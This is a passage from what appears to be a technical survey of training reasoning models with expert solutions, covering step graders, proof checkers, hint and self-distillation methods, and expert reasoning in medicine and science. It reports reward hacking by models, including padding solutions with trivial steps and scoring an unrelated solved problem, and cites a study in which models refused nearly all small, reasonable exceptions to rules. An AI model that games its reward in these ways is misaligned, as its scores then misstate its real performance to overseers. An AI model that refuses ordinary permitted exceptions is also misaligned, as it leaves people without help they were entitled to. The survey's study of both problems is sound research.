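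To fix this, the team kept a solution only if the sampled continuations and a judging model agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. The two final step graders scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. They also beat the majority vote at picking solutions, with 67.6% and 69.3%, but an answer grader the size of the larger one reached 68.9%. And o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no training as a step grader, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when the team prompted it to look for errors.

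### Why DeepSeek dropped step graders

DeepSeek tried step graders for R1 but decided against them. *DeepSeek-R1* describes them as good at ranking finished answers, but concludes that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify the extra computation.

Steps are hard to define when a solution isn't neatly laid out. Later researchers have tried to automate the division into steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes one method that starts a new step wherever the model is unsure of its next token, and another that prompts a language model to cut the trace into coherent parts. In long traces, reasoning models also often make a mistake and later correct it. The rule that everything after the first mistake is wrong gives no credit for the correction.

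DeepSeek also doubted that anyone could label steps well enough at scale, because automatic labels might not be good enough and people can't label that many steps. The Qwen results, published the same month, support the concern about automatic labels.

The last problem is reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. DeepSeek considers this inevitable once a learned step grader supplies the reward, and retraining the grader takes more computing. *ScalePRM* (2025) documents some crude examples. When part of the reward was the share of correct steps, models broke simple operations into many tiny steps. If three out of four steps are right, the share is 75%, but padding the solution until 19 out of 20 are right raises it to 95% without fixing the mistake. Under another scoring rule, models put the whole solution into a single step, so one approval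 earned full marks. Some added an unrelated problem they had already solved, and the grader scored that one instead. Their training reward was at its maximum while their test accuracy was close to zero.

Rules about format and penalties on the number of steps can block these tricks. Stopping a model from writing steps that merely sound right is harder, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as the main danger of step rewards. A partial defense is to count the grader's opinion only when the answer is right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method for programming that adds a reward for good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. A persuasive but wrong solution then gets no reward, but the method also can't give partial credit for failed attempts.

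### Graders that explain themselves

Early step graders output only a number. Many newer ones write a critique of the step and then a verdict, and the probability of the word "correct" can serve as the score. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) trains such a grader on a small, filtered set of model-written critiques, whereas number-only graders typically need large sets of step labels. *StepWiser* (2025) trains the grader's reasoning with reinforcement learning, using labels that come from comparing sampled continuations.

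Critiques are another kind of expert writing that AI can learn from. The training method in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) allows for a reference critique, which a person can write. But graders can also exploit their rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes graders that were rewarded for matching people's critiques. When the reward depended on how many of the human points they covered, they wrote far too many criticisms. Under a stricter measure, they eventually kept repeating the same criticism.

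Ten months after the R1 paper, DeepSeek itself published a grader of this kind. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted to train a model to write proofs, which have no final answer to check. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader learned to list a proof's problems and then give a score, and its reward was

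1 − |its score − the expert's score|

This reward has the same weakness as answer-only reward. A grader that gives a flawed proof the correct score of 0 gets full marks even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. DeepSeek therefore had experts rate the critiques, and trained a second grader on those ratings to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating, so an invented flaw earns nothing. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

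As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find. DeepSeek began by giving its experts several machine-written critiques of each proof, so that they could confirm problems instead of searching for them. Later it automated the confirmation too. The grader critiqued each proof many times, and the second grader checked every reported problem. If enough critiques with the lowest score passed this check, the proof got that score. If the second grader confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these labels entirely replaced human ones, and in DeepSeek's spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments.

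The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a lot of computing per problem. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grader. DeepSeek's experts scored whole proofs and critiques, not single steps, but a proof could earn full marks only if every step had a clear justification.

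### Proof checkers

In formal mathematics, a program can grade every step, and persuasive wording can't get a wrong step accepted. Lean, for example, is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof consists of commands called tactics, each of which turns the current goal into simpler ones, and Lean reports an error wherever a tactic fails.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned these reports into rewards. If a proof passes, all its tactics get the top reward. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get one value, and the failing tactic and everything after it get another. The method adds this signal, at the first token of each tactic, to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole proof. On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems in formal language, their main model proved 59.2% of the theorems within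 64 attempts, up from 56.7% before this training. On ProofNet, a set of university-level theorems, its score stayed at about 19%. Kim and Yun report that the method beat rewarding only whole proofs in most settings.

Those gains are modest, which makes sense because Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so a proof can't pass by luck the way a numerical answer can. Rewarding whole proofs already rules out faulty reasoning, and the step signal adds only the location of the failure. Lean also doesn't check whether a valid tactic helps complete the proof, so a model could fill a failed proof with correct but pointless steps.

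Most expert reasoning isn't written in a formal language, so a proof checker like Lean can't check it. Grading a doctor's inference from a blood test or a lawyer's reading of a clause still depends on people or on models that imitate their judgment.

### What people still grade in 2026

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists people, sampled continuations and automated judges as the common sources of step labels. Recent projects rely mostly on the automatic sources. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) produced about a million labeled steps from formal planning problems. Training on these steps also improved graders outside mathematics, the only subject PRM800K covers. The PRIME method needs no step labels because it derives step rewards from whether final answers were right. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) cites results in which a grader trained alongside the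 model gave better rewards than human labels did on long tasks using software tools.

People still set the standard that automatic labels have to meet. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) used language models to label steps for a grader of data-analysis work. Experts checked the categories of error, supplied examples for the prompt and reviewed a sample of 100 labels. The labels were right 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. People also label steps for tests of graders. For *GRACE* (2026), which tests whether each step of a model's reasoning is faithful to a source text, annotators choose a type of error for each unfaithful step, explain it in writing and rate their own confidence.

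Models that grade reasoning steps still need to be tested against correct labels. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini-3.1, classified 94.1% of steps correctly in artificial logic problems. But it found the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of problems, since that requires classifying every step up to that point correctly. Later models may well do better, but checking whether they do will also require correct labels.

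We don't know how many step labels the leading companies still buy. DeepSeek's account suggests that experts matter most at the start, when no grader is good enough to label proofs, and later for proofs that automatic checks can't settle, which DeepSeek either discarded or sent to experts. The Qwen team discarded about 60% of its data because its two automatic methods disagreed, and an expert's judgment would probably add the most on those solutions.

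Grading hard problems is expensive, but an expert can grade more solutions in an hour than they can write. By the earlier estimate, an expert needs an hour to solve a problem and half an hour to check the steps of each attempt, at $86 an hour. Solving one problem and grading nine attempts at it would cost about $473, close to the $484 for one usable expert trace. If all nine attempts miss the same step, though, the trace is the better purchase.

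## Using expert solutions on problems the model cannot solve

An expert's solution can supply a step that a model always misses, but fine-tuning on the text as written often makes the model worse because of the distribution gap. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 have the model write its own text instead. During training, they put the expert's solution in a prompt or use it to score what the model writes.

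These methods risk teaching a model to write steps that reach an answer it already has but don't justify it. For example, a model told that 12 pens cost 8 pounds can write 12 − 4 = 8 without any reason to subtract 4. A model that learns to do this will do badly on new problems, where it isn't given the answer. STaR ran the same risk when it showed the model the answer and asked for reasoning.

### Starting the solution for the model

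The simplest approach is to give the model the first few lines of an expert's solution. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 128 attempts. They cut each human solution at evenly spaced points and kept, as a hint, the shortest opening from which the model reached the right answer at least once. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model with GRPO on every problem, both with and without its hint. The reward depended only on the final answer. The hint was part of the prompt, so the model was never trained to predict the expert's words.

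| Training on the hard problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuning on hints plus the model's own correct endings | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |
| Answer-only reward | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Answer-only reward with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |

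Answer-only reward worked surprisingly well on problems the model supposedly could not solve. A model that solves a problem once in 500 tries on average has a 77% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so some of these problems were probably very hard rather than unsolvable. The models also trained on these problems, so AIME 2025 is the fairer test of general ability.

Hints mattered more when the training set also contained easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems mixed in, the model trained with answer-only reward and no hints solved 2.2% of the hard problems on a single try, while the one trained with hints solved 14.0%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards, at the expense of those where it earns none. On AIME 2025, however, the two models scored almost the same (61.9% and 62.0%).

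The researchers suggest that practice with hints helps the model solve problems without them because it first learns to finish from a promising position, and then only has to reach a similar position by itself. Reasoning models also go back over earlier steps, so hinted attempts include practice on the part that the hint covered. To test this, the team told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the hint. The model then solved more problems with hints but did worse without them.

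The model must follow instructions well enough to build on an opening it would never have written. Qu and colleagues expect hints to fail when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires, and suggest that such problems may need training on the expert's solution instead.

### Rewriting the solution in the model's own manner

Training with hints and a reward based only on the final answer doesn't work for proofs, because they have no final answer to check. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), a method that doesn't need one.

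First, a frozen copy of the model receives the problem and the expert's solution. It is instructed to solve the problem as if for the first time, derive every intermediate result and never mention the expert's solution. In one geometry problem, the expert had skipped the proof that an angle was acute, and the model's rewrite included it. The rewritten solutions to the competition problems were about four times as long as the originals.

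Reasoning models often mentioned the expert's solution anyway, and they checked their work less. For these models, two copies of the model write the trace together, and only one is given the solution. The copy without the solution proposes each token. The copy with the solution accepts the token if it gives it a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise picks a token itself. In the pens problem, the copy without the solution might propose "−" after "12". If the other copy gives "−" a probability of 0.2, it rejects the token and will probably write "/".

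Some rewritten traces still contain after-the-fact justification. In one, the model ignored the irrational part of a result so that the rest would match the expert's number. The second step is meant to keep the model from learning to do this. A program reduces the expert's solution to a list of numbers, and another frozen copy of the model receives only that list and the final answer. In the pens example, it would receive the answer 8 and the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 12. This copy is more likely to jump between known results, for example by writing 12 − 4 = 8.

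Training then minimizes this loss, summed over the tokens of the rewritten trace:

L = Σ [KL(S ‖ T) − γ × KL(S ‖ N)]

Here S, T and N are three sets of probabilities for the next token, given the trace so far:

- S comes from the model in training, which has only the problem.
- T comes from the copy with the full solution.
- N comes from the copy with the list of results.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It sums S × log(S/T) over the tokens and is zero when the two sets are identical. The first term therefore pulls the model toward the copy with the full solution, and the second pushes it away from the copy that jumps between results. The researchers set γ, the strength of the push, to 0.1.

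Suppose only "/" and "−" are possible after "12". The copy with the full solution gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the copy with the list gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With the first term alone, the loss is lowest when the model also gives 0.8 and 0.2. With both terms, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are proportional to (T / N^γ)^(1/(1 − γ)), which gives 0.84 and 0.16, so the penalty is a small correction.

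### What the rewritten solutions achieved

Mendes and colleagues used two sets of human solutions. The first contains solutions from an online community to 417 AIME problems from 1985 to 2023 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts each. They used the second, 669 olympiad proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the American olympiad team, to train Qwen3 reasoning models.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@128, both in percent. NuRL, in the fourth row, adds high-level hints when ordinary attempts fail.

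| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | BeyondAIME | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 / 33.5 | 4.1 / 41.0 | 9.8 / 51.7 |
| GRPO, same 417 problems | 7.7 / 32.8 | 4.2 / 40.0 | 9.0 / 53.3 |
| GRPO, over 40,000 other problems | 7.7 / 27.8 | 4.9 / 27.0 | 12.0 / 41.7 |
| GRPO, then hints | 8.0 / 30.8 | 3.3 / 36.0 | 11.0 / 46.7 |
| DAIL | 6.4 / 37.8 | 4.3 / 46.0 | 8.8 / 63.3 |

Fine-tuning on the original solutions made the model worse, and so did STaR's method of reasoning from a known answer. The model trained with DAIL solved the most problems within 128 tries (pass@128) on all three tests, but its first-try success rate (pass@1) fell slightly on two of them. On the AIME, one of those two, it solved 38 of the 60 problems within 128 tries, up from 31 before training.

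The paper's main result is a gain of up to 31% in pass@128. The largest gain in the table is 11.6 percentage points, a 22% increase over the starting score, so the 31% presumably comes from a Qwen3 model.

A higher pass@128 is useful only if something can pick the correct attempt out of 128. A proof checker or software tests can do this, but a user with one answer to a medical question can't. The trained model might also be a better starting point for training with answer-only reward, because it would produce fewer groups in which every attempt fails. This benefit would require large groups, though, since the share of AIME problems with at least one success rose from 36.1% to 43.5% with 32 attempts, but only from 24.4% to 25.2% with eight.

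The same trade-off appeared on small maze puzzles. GRPO raised pass@1 from 13.5% to 43.5%, while DAIL raised it to 20.6%. But given 128 attempts per maze, the GRPO model solved 48% of the mazes, while the DAIL model solved all of them.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the rewriting. On BeyondAIME, pass@128 was 41% before training, 44% with only the first term of the loss, and 46% with the penalty added. The test has 100 problems, so the penalty added two solved problems. The method needs a fairly capable model. On the same test, Llama-3.1-8B's pass@128 stayed at 24% and its pass@1 fell from 0.64% to 0.47%.

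Mendes and colleagues say that such expert solutions could cost more than $1,000 each, about twice the earlier estimate of $484 for a usable trace. At $1,000 each, the 669 proofs would cost $669,000, though the researchers used existing ones with Chen's permission. Computing costs little by comparison once the traces are rewritten. One pass through them takes about 0.1 hours on an H100 GPU, while the GRPO runs needed at least 8.7 hours per pass.

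### Rewarding steps that resemble the expert's

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, from researchers at Google and UCLA, uses the expert's solution to score the model one step at a time. A program splits the solution into steps and turns each into an exercise. The model gets the problem and the expert's earlier steps, thinks in any way it likes, then writes the next step. Only that step is scored, by how closely its text matches the expert's:

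R = 2M / T

M is the number of matching characters, and T is the total number of characters in the two steps. To find M, the program finds the longest stretch of text that the two steps share, then looks for more matches to the left and right of it. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. GRPO then compares the rewards within a group as usual.

Suppose the expert's step is "12/3=4":

| Model's step | M | T | Reward |
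|---|---|---|---|
| 12/3=4 | 6 | 12 | 1.00 |
| 12/3=5 | 5 | 12 | 0.83 |
| 2/3*12=8 | 4 | 14 | 0.57 |
| 12-4=8 | 3 | 12 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the program matches "12" and then "=", so the reward is 2 × 3 / 12 = 0.50. The third row is a correct solution that uses a different method, yet it scores well below the wrong sum in the second row. If these four attempts formed a group, the mean reward would be 0.73, so GRPO would reinforce the wrong sum and discourage the correct solution in the third row. In a longer step, one wrong digit would reduce the reward even less.

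The method still worked better than the alternatives on small models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 hard problems and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests. The model started at 24.6%. Fine-tuning on the full traces lowered this to 16.6%, and answer-only reward left it at 24.5%. Rewarding steps similar to the expert's raised it to 27.6%, and adding answer-only reward afterward raised it to 28.3%. Rewarding similarity across the whole solution at once gave 25.9%, so dividing the solution into steps helped. These differences are small, given that two of the tests have 30 problems each, which makes one problem worth 3.3 points on those tests.

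The gains were larger in programming, where each step is a command and differences in wording matter less. When given the files that needed changing, the trained model fixed 14.8% of real software bugs, compared with 8.4% for a model fine-tuned on expert traces and 5.8% for the original model.

The experts in these experiments were stronger models: DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for programming. The researchers kept only the DeepSeek-R1 solutions written in numbered steps with titles, and found that giving the model the title of the next step improved results. Human solutions are rarely so orderly, so using them would probably make the scores noisier.

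The method leaves less room for after-the-fact justification, because the model has to generate its reasoning before it has access to the expert's step. But the reward doesn't score that reasoning, so a model could reach the right step through bad reasoning.

### Learning from a copy that has the solution

On-policy self-distillation uses the reference solution without rewriting it. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) have the model attempt a problem without help. A frozen copy of the model, with the reference solution in its prompt, then processes the attempt and computes probabilities for the next token at each position. Training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's. Suppose the model has written "12" and gives "/" a probability of 0.3 and "−" 0.6, while the copy gives them 0.8 and 0.1. Training should then make "/" more likely, even if the attempt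 ends in a wrong answer.

Zhao and colleagues' method used one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. On three sets of competition problems, the method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 37.1% to 42.5%, while GRPO reached 37.7% at its best. At 8 billion parameters, the method raised the score from 61.8% to 63.4%, and GRPO reached 64.0%. The reference solutions were written by a stronger model, not by people.

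Later work casts doubt on whether the solutions caused these gains. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, repeated the training with a teaching copy that had only the problem. After 100 steps, models taught this way scored 15.2 points higher at 4 billion parameters, and 8.6 points higher at 8 billion, than models taught by a copy with the solution. The large gains appeared when the teaching copy had Qwen3's thinking mode on, which adds a long block of reasoning before the answer, and the model in training had it off. The model was probably learning to reason at length from the copy.

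The solution helped the 4-billion-parameter copy solve 64.2% of a set of very hard problems, up from 1.1% without it. But when the researchers examined the solutions that improved across all three model sizes, they judged only 45.7% to be self-contained, and a third closely reproduced the reference. The copy was also poor at spotting mistakes, flagging at most 25.5% of the unfinished attempts that contained an error.

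He, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* that the usual training formula can push a model away from the copy. Stylistic words tend to dominate the loss, so the method caps how much each possible token can add. But the model is no longer pulled toward a token that exceeds the cap. In the example, "/" adds 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.3) = 0.78 to the loss, far above the very low cap that He and colleagues used. They show that the model then trains toward a different target, which for "/" is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Training therefore lowers the model's probability of "/" from 0.3 to 0.24, even though the copy prefers "/".

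They then deliberately trained models away from the copy. With its thinking mode off, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 26.5% to 73.8% on the 2024 AIME, and its responses became almost four times as long. When the copy received solutions to unrelated problems, the model still reached 71.5%. Zhao and colleagues measured 75.8% for the same model with thinking mode on and no extra training, so the method seems to have brought out reasoning that the model already had.

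Training a model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the solution can badly hurt its performance. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" in a 7-billion-parameter model's responses. The model used about 183 of these words per response when it worked alone and 9 when it had the full solution. Fine-tuning it on 800 correct responses written with the solution cut its score on the 2024 AIME from 54.8% to 20.2%. When it was fine-tuned instead on 800 correct responses it had written unaided, it scored 51.0%.

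A model that is given the solution has little reason to express doubt, but a model working without it needs to notice when an approach is failing. In chemistry, the same kind of training shortened responses and improved scores. Kim and colleagues suggest that confident, compressed reasoning works when the training covers a narrow range of tasks but fails on unfamiliar tasks.

Some researchers now give the copy less information. *MASS* (Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) hides different parts of a solution in several versions and combines the resulting predictions, so that the copy doesn't settle on one line of reasoning. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) replaces the full solution with an outline of how the problem was solved. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) describes a method that learns how much of the reference reasoning to reveal. Higher scores alone won't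 show that any of these models learned from the solution, since a copy that isn't given a solution can also produce large gains.

### Experts that never explain themselves

Some experts supply only their moves. A poker program, for example, can calculate a nearly perfect strategy without producing any written reasoning. In *LeAct*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (Princeton, 2026) try to reconstruct reasoning that would lead to such moves.

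For each situation in a game, the model gets a rough description of the expert's strategy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight explanations. Each explanation z of a move y in a situation x then gets a score:

Δ = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x)

The first term uses the model's probability of making the expert's move after reading the explanation, and the second uses its probability when it reasons without having been told the move. Suppose the expert's move is to fold. If the model would fold 20% of the time by itself and 60% after reading the explanation, the score is log(0.6 / 0.2) = 1.10. If the explanation lowers the chance to 15%, the score is −0.29. The method keeps up to two explanations with positive scores and fine-tunes the model to write them, followed by the expert's strategy. It then repeats the process with the improved model.

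Yang and colleagues compared this method with two others. One imitated the expert's moves alone. The other had the model reason forward and kept the attempts closest to the expert's strategy. In a simplified poker game with about a billion situations, their model beat the other two by about 0.06 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger forced bet). In a smaller game, it also did better than the other two on card ranks that never appeared in training, though it did much worse on these than on familiar ranks. Choosing explanations at random instead of by score gave worse results.

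In a robotics simulation, the trained model placed 58% of the cubes correctly on new stacking tasks, compared with 40% after direct imitation. The "expert" solutions were successful runs by leading language models. In the poker experiments, the 8-billion-parameter student also had to start from a leading model's examples, because it couldn't write useful explanations at first.

The score measures whether an explanation leads to the expert's move, not whether the explanation is true. "This hand is hopeless, so fold" would score well even for a decent hand that the expert folds for a subtler reason. Hiding the exact probabilities keeps the model from copying them, but the description still reveals the move. The results on new situations are somewhat reassuring, because there the model had to write its explanation without access to the expert's move.

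### Choosing a method

| Method | What the expert provides | Answer key needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | The opening of a solution | Yes | The model may not be able to build on the hint |
| Rewriting (DAIL) | A full solution | No | Little or no gain on the first attempt |
| Step similarity | A solution in clear, separate steps | No | Correct steps can score badly if the wording differs |
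| Self-teaching | A full solution | No | The gain may have nothing to do with the solution |
| Inferred reasoning (LeAct) | Moves only | No | A false explanation can still lead to the right move |

For hard problems with checkable answers, hints are the safest method to try first. The hint normally stops before the answer, so the model can't work backward from it, although it can still reach the answer by luck. For proofs, rewriting has the best evidence. The main experiments on both methods used solutions written by people. The evidence for the other three methods comes from solutions or moves produced by programs and stronger models, so it's less certain that they would work with a human expert's notes.

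Before paying for solutions, a developer can run the chosen method on a few dozen existing ones, then repeat the run with the solutions swapped between problems. If the swapped solutions work equally well, the model isn't learning from the experts' reasoning. It also helps to have someone read a sample of the rewritten traces without seeing the expert's solution and mark every result that appears before the trace derives it.

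## Tasks with no answer key

Most experiments so far used problems whose answers a program can check, but much expert work has no answer key. People disagree about whether a shop should take back a torn shirt, and doctors may need years to confirm a diagnosis. It is hard to reward a model for its final answers alone on such tasks, because there is little to compare them with. A developer can instead buy experts' written reasoning, collect only their decisions, or have them write criteria for marking the model's answers.

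### Decisions with and without reasons

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) compared training AI on people's decisions with training it on their decisions and reasons. The researchers gave 303 people in the United States ten scenarios in which following a rule might be unreasonable. In one, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest bag costs more. Each scenario had six versions, and each person saw one at random, answered yes or no and explained why. In the flour scenario, the price varied from $10.01 to $25. At $10.01, 92.3% of people would buy the flour. Models from four companies refused almost every exception, however small.

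The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of two models, each on the responses to a single scenario. They measured the gap between a model and people as the difference between their refusal rates, averaged over the versions. If 40% of people refuse and the model refuses 90% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
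| Decisions only | 29.3 (303 people, 4 scenarios) | 16.2 (303 people, 10 scenarios) |
| Decisions and explanations | 15.9 (50 people, 5 scenarios) | 21.9 (303 people, 10 scenarios) |
| Decisions and explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Training on explanations helped GPT-4o far more than training on decisions alone, even with a sixth as many people. But OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets, so the two figures cover different scenarios. The flour scenario, for example, counts only toward the 15.9 figure. The Gemini comparison used the same people and scenarios for both kinds of training, and decisions alone worked better. So the paper's claim that explanations were critical holds only for GPT-4o, where the comparison is less well controlled.

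The training text put "Yes" or "No" before the reason, so an explanation could not influence the answer at test time, and any benefit must have come from training. Fifty responses of about 18 words each contain some 900 words to learn from, compared with 303 words in the bare decisions. This may be why the explanations helped more per person.

Both models' answers also moved closer to people's on scenarios they hadn't trained on. To check that the models hadn't just become more lenient, the researchers compared their refusals with people's, with the versions of each scenario arranged in every possible order. The match was best in the true order, so the models had learned to refuse more often when the breach was worse. These transfer figures come from models trained on explanations, so we can't use them to judge whether training on explanations transfers better than training on decisions.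 Oddly, Gemini did better on new scenarios than on familiar ones, possibly because pooling the results of ten models canceled out some of their errors.

The writers were lay people, each paid $2.73 for about 11 minutes' work. That is roughly 27 cents per explained decision, compared with the earlier estimate of $484 for a checked expert trace. Lay people know as much as anyone about everyday tasks like buying flour, but they may know less than professionals about welfare rules. 79.1% of them would also have given food stamps immediately to a family one dollar over the income limit, and a real welfare officer might know of legal reasons not to. The researchers acknowledge that professionals may follow the rules more closely.

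### Reasoning from clinicians' case reports

Doctors already publish explanations of difficult diagnoses. In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with 98,994 open-access case reports. They kept those that discussed alternative diagnoses and had OpenAI's o4-mini turn each one into a description of the patient, a list of the author's reasons and a final diagnosis. A second model removed unfaithful or implausible cases, which left 14,489.

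Four physicians checked 100 cases and found no invented details in 98% of them. In 92%, the diagnosis was faithful to the article and could reasonably be inferred from the description, and in 93% the reasoning was faithful and clinically relevant. So in about one case in twelve, the model may have to give a diagnosis that the description doesn't support.

The extracted reasons were a list of points and quotations. Each model in training first had to turn the list into continuous prose without adding anything. The researchers did this to keep a stronger model's knowledge out of the traces. It probably also narrowed the distribution gap, much as rewriting did for mathematical solutions.

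The table shows the percentage of cases diagnosed correctly before and after fine-tuning. The New England Journal of Medicine cases come from the journal's published case conferences. They are often much longer, and none were in the training set.

| Model | New case reports, one attempt | New case reports, any of ten attempts | Journal cases, one attempt | Journal cases, any of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
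| MedReason-8B | 24.8 → 30.3 | 38.2 → 50.1 | 16.9 → 17.9 | 29.5 → 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 → 27.8 | 33.2 → 47.9 | 7.0 → 16.9 | 21.2 → 30.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.4 → 24.9 | 28.7 → 42.5 | 7.0 → 12.9 | 12.3 → 25.2 |

Every score rose, a better result than plain imitation of human solutions achieved in competition mathematics. This training used far more traces, and the models had more to learn. MedReason-8B, which had already trained on synthetic medical reasoning, gained the least on a single attempt and almost nothing on the journal cases.

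The results don't include a model trained on the same cases and diagnoses without the reasoning. Training a small model on thirteen thousand descriptions of rare diseases, labeled with the disease names, would probably improve its diagnoses too, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the clinicians' reasoning.

Wu and colleagues also measured reasoning recall, the share of the clinician's reasons that appear in the model's trace. The abstract reports average relative gains of 29% in accuracy and 41% in recall, but the results table implies that these two figures are swapped. When possible, the researchers measured recall on an attempt with the correct diagnosis, so a model that gets more cases right may have higher recall for that reason alone. Longer traces also tended to have higher recall.

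Recall doesn't penalize a model for adding bad reasons. For a patient who developed psychosis after a liver transplant, the fine-tuned Llama model correctly diagnosed schizophrenia and mentioned all three of the clinician's reasons, so it got a perfect score. But in its trace, the model also ruled out organ rejection from missed medication because the drug's level in the blood was low, even though missed doses would cause a low level.

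### Expert discussions as examples

Experts' reasoning can also guide a model without any training. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) built Dr. CaBot around an existing reasoning model. For each new patient, it retrieves two similar cases from over 6,000 published ones as examples of expert reasoning, then searches the medical literature. It scored 81% on text questions drawn from the journal's case conferences, compared with 76% for OpenAI's o3 alone. The gain could come from the examples, the literature search or both.

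Five physicians read two discussions of each of 31 cases, one by Dr. CaBot and one by the original human expert, without knowing who had written which. They named the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials. Random guessing would get about 31 right, so the physicians seem to have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, although the researchers conclude that they couldn't tell the two apart. The physicians also rated Dr. CaBot's discussions higher on average, including for how well they justified each possible diagnosis.

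A harder test used referral letters for 72 patients whose doctors had failed to find a diagnosis. Dr. CaBot listed the right broad category of disease for 50 of them and the specific disease or gene for 46. Only 26 of the 72 patients received a diagnosis through the program they were referred to, so for the rest, an answer counted as right if it matched the leading hypothesis of the specialists who reviewed the records. Among the 26 with a diagnosis, Dr. CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 13. Some letters already mentioned the diagnosis. In a group of 26 letters that didn't, Dr. CaBot succeeded for only eight.

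### Reasons in scientific papers

Scientists often explain in passing why they chose a method. In *MUSE*, Cohen and Hope (2026) used language models to collect 32,557 such explanations from papers, each with the problem and the chosen solution. They trained two 32-billion-parameter models in two ways. One version learned to give a solution straight from the problem, and the other learned to write the reason before the solution. Both versions went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, with a language model as the main judge.

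GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 10 on 156 problems from papers published after the models' training data ended. For Qwen3-32B:

| Training | Novelty | Feasibility | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.21 | 7.21 | 4.53 |
| Solutions only | 3.09 | 6.89 | 3.22 |
| Reasons and solutions | 3.80 | 7.18 | 4.05 |

Training with reasons worked better than training on solutions alone, but the untrained model did best on all three measures, so the reasons mostly reduced the damage done by the training. For the other model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, adding reasons made no significant difference. Models trained with reasons also wrote a reason before each solution at test time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of any gain came from what they learned and how much came from thinking first.

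AI judges shaped almost every stage. In an audit by Claude Opus 5.5, only 61.5% of the records passed every check, and the stated reason was the authors' own in 74.3%. Another Claude model had rewritten the records, so Cohen and Hope warn that the auditor may not be independent. They published its samples for people to check. GPT-5 may also have preferred some solutions for their style. The model trained with reasons wrote longer solutions, which AI judges may favor, although its solutions were longer even when it lost. Until scientists have judged the proposals, the experiment is weak evidence that reasons improve scientific work.

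### Paying experts for marking criteria

The main alternative to writing traces is to write a rubric for marking the model's answers. A language model checks each answer against the criteria, and the share of criteria met becomes the reward. As with step graders in mathematics, the model being trained writes its own text, so the expert's style doesn't matter. Partial credit also helps GRPO, because attempts that all fall short can still earn different rewards.

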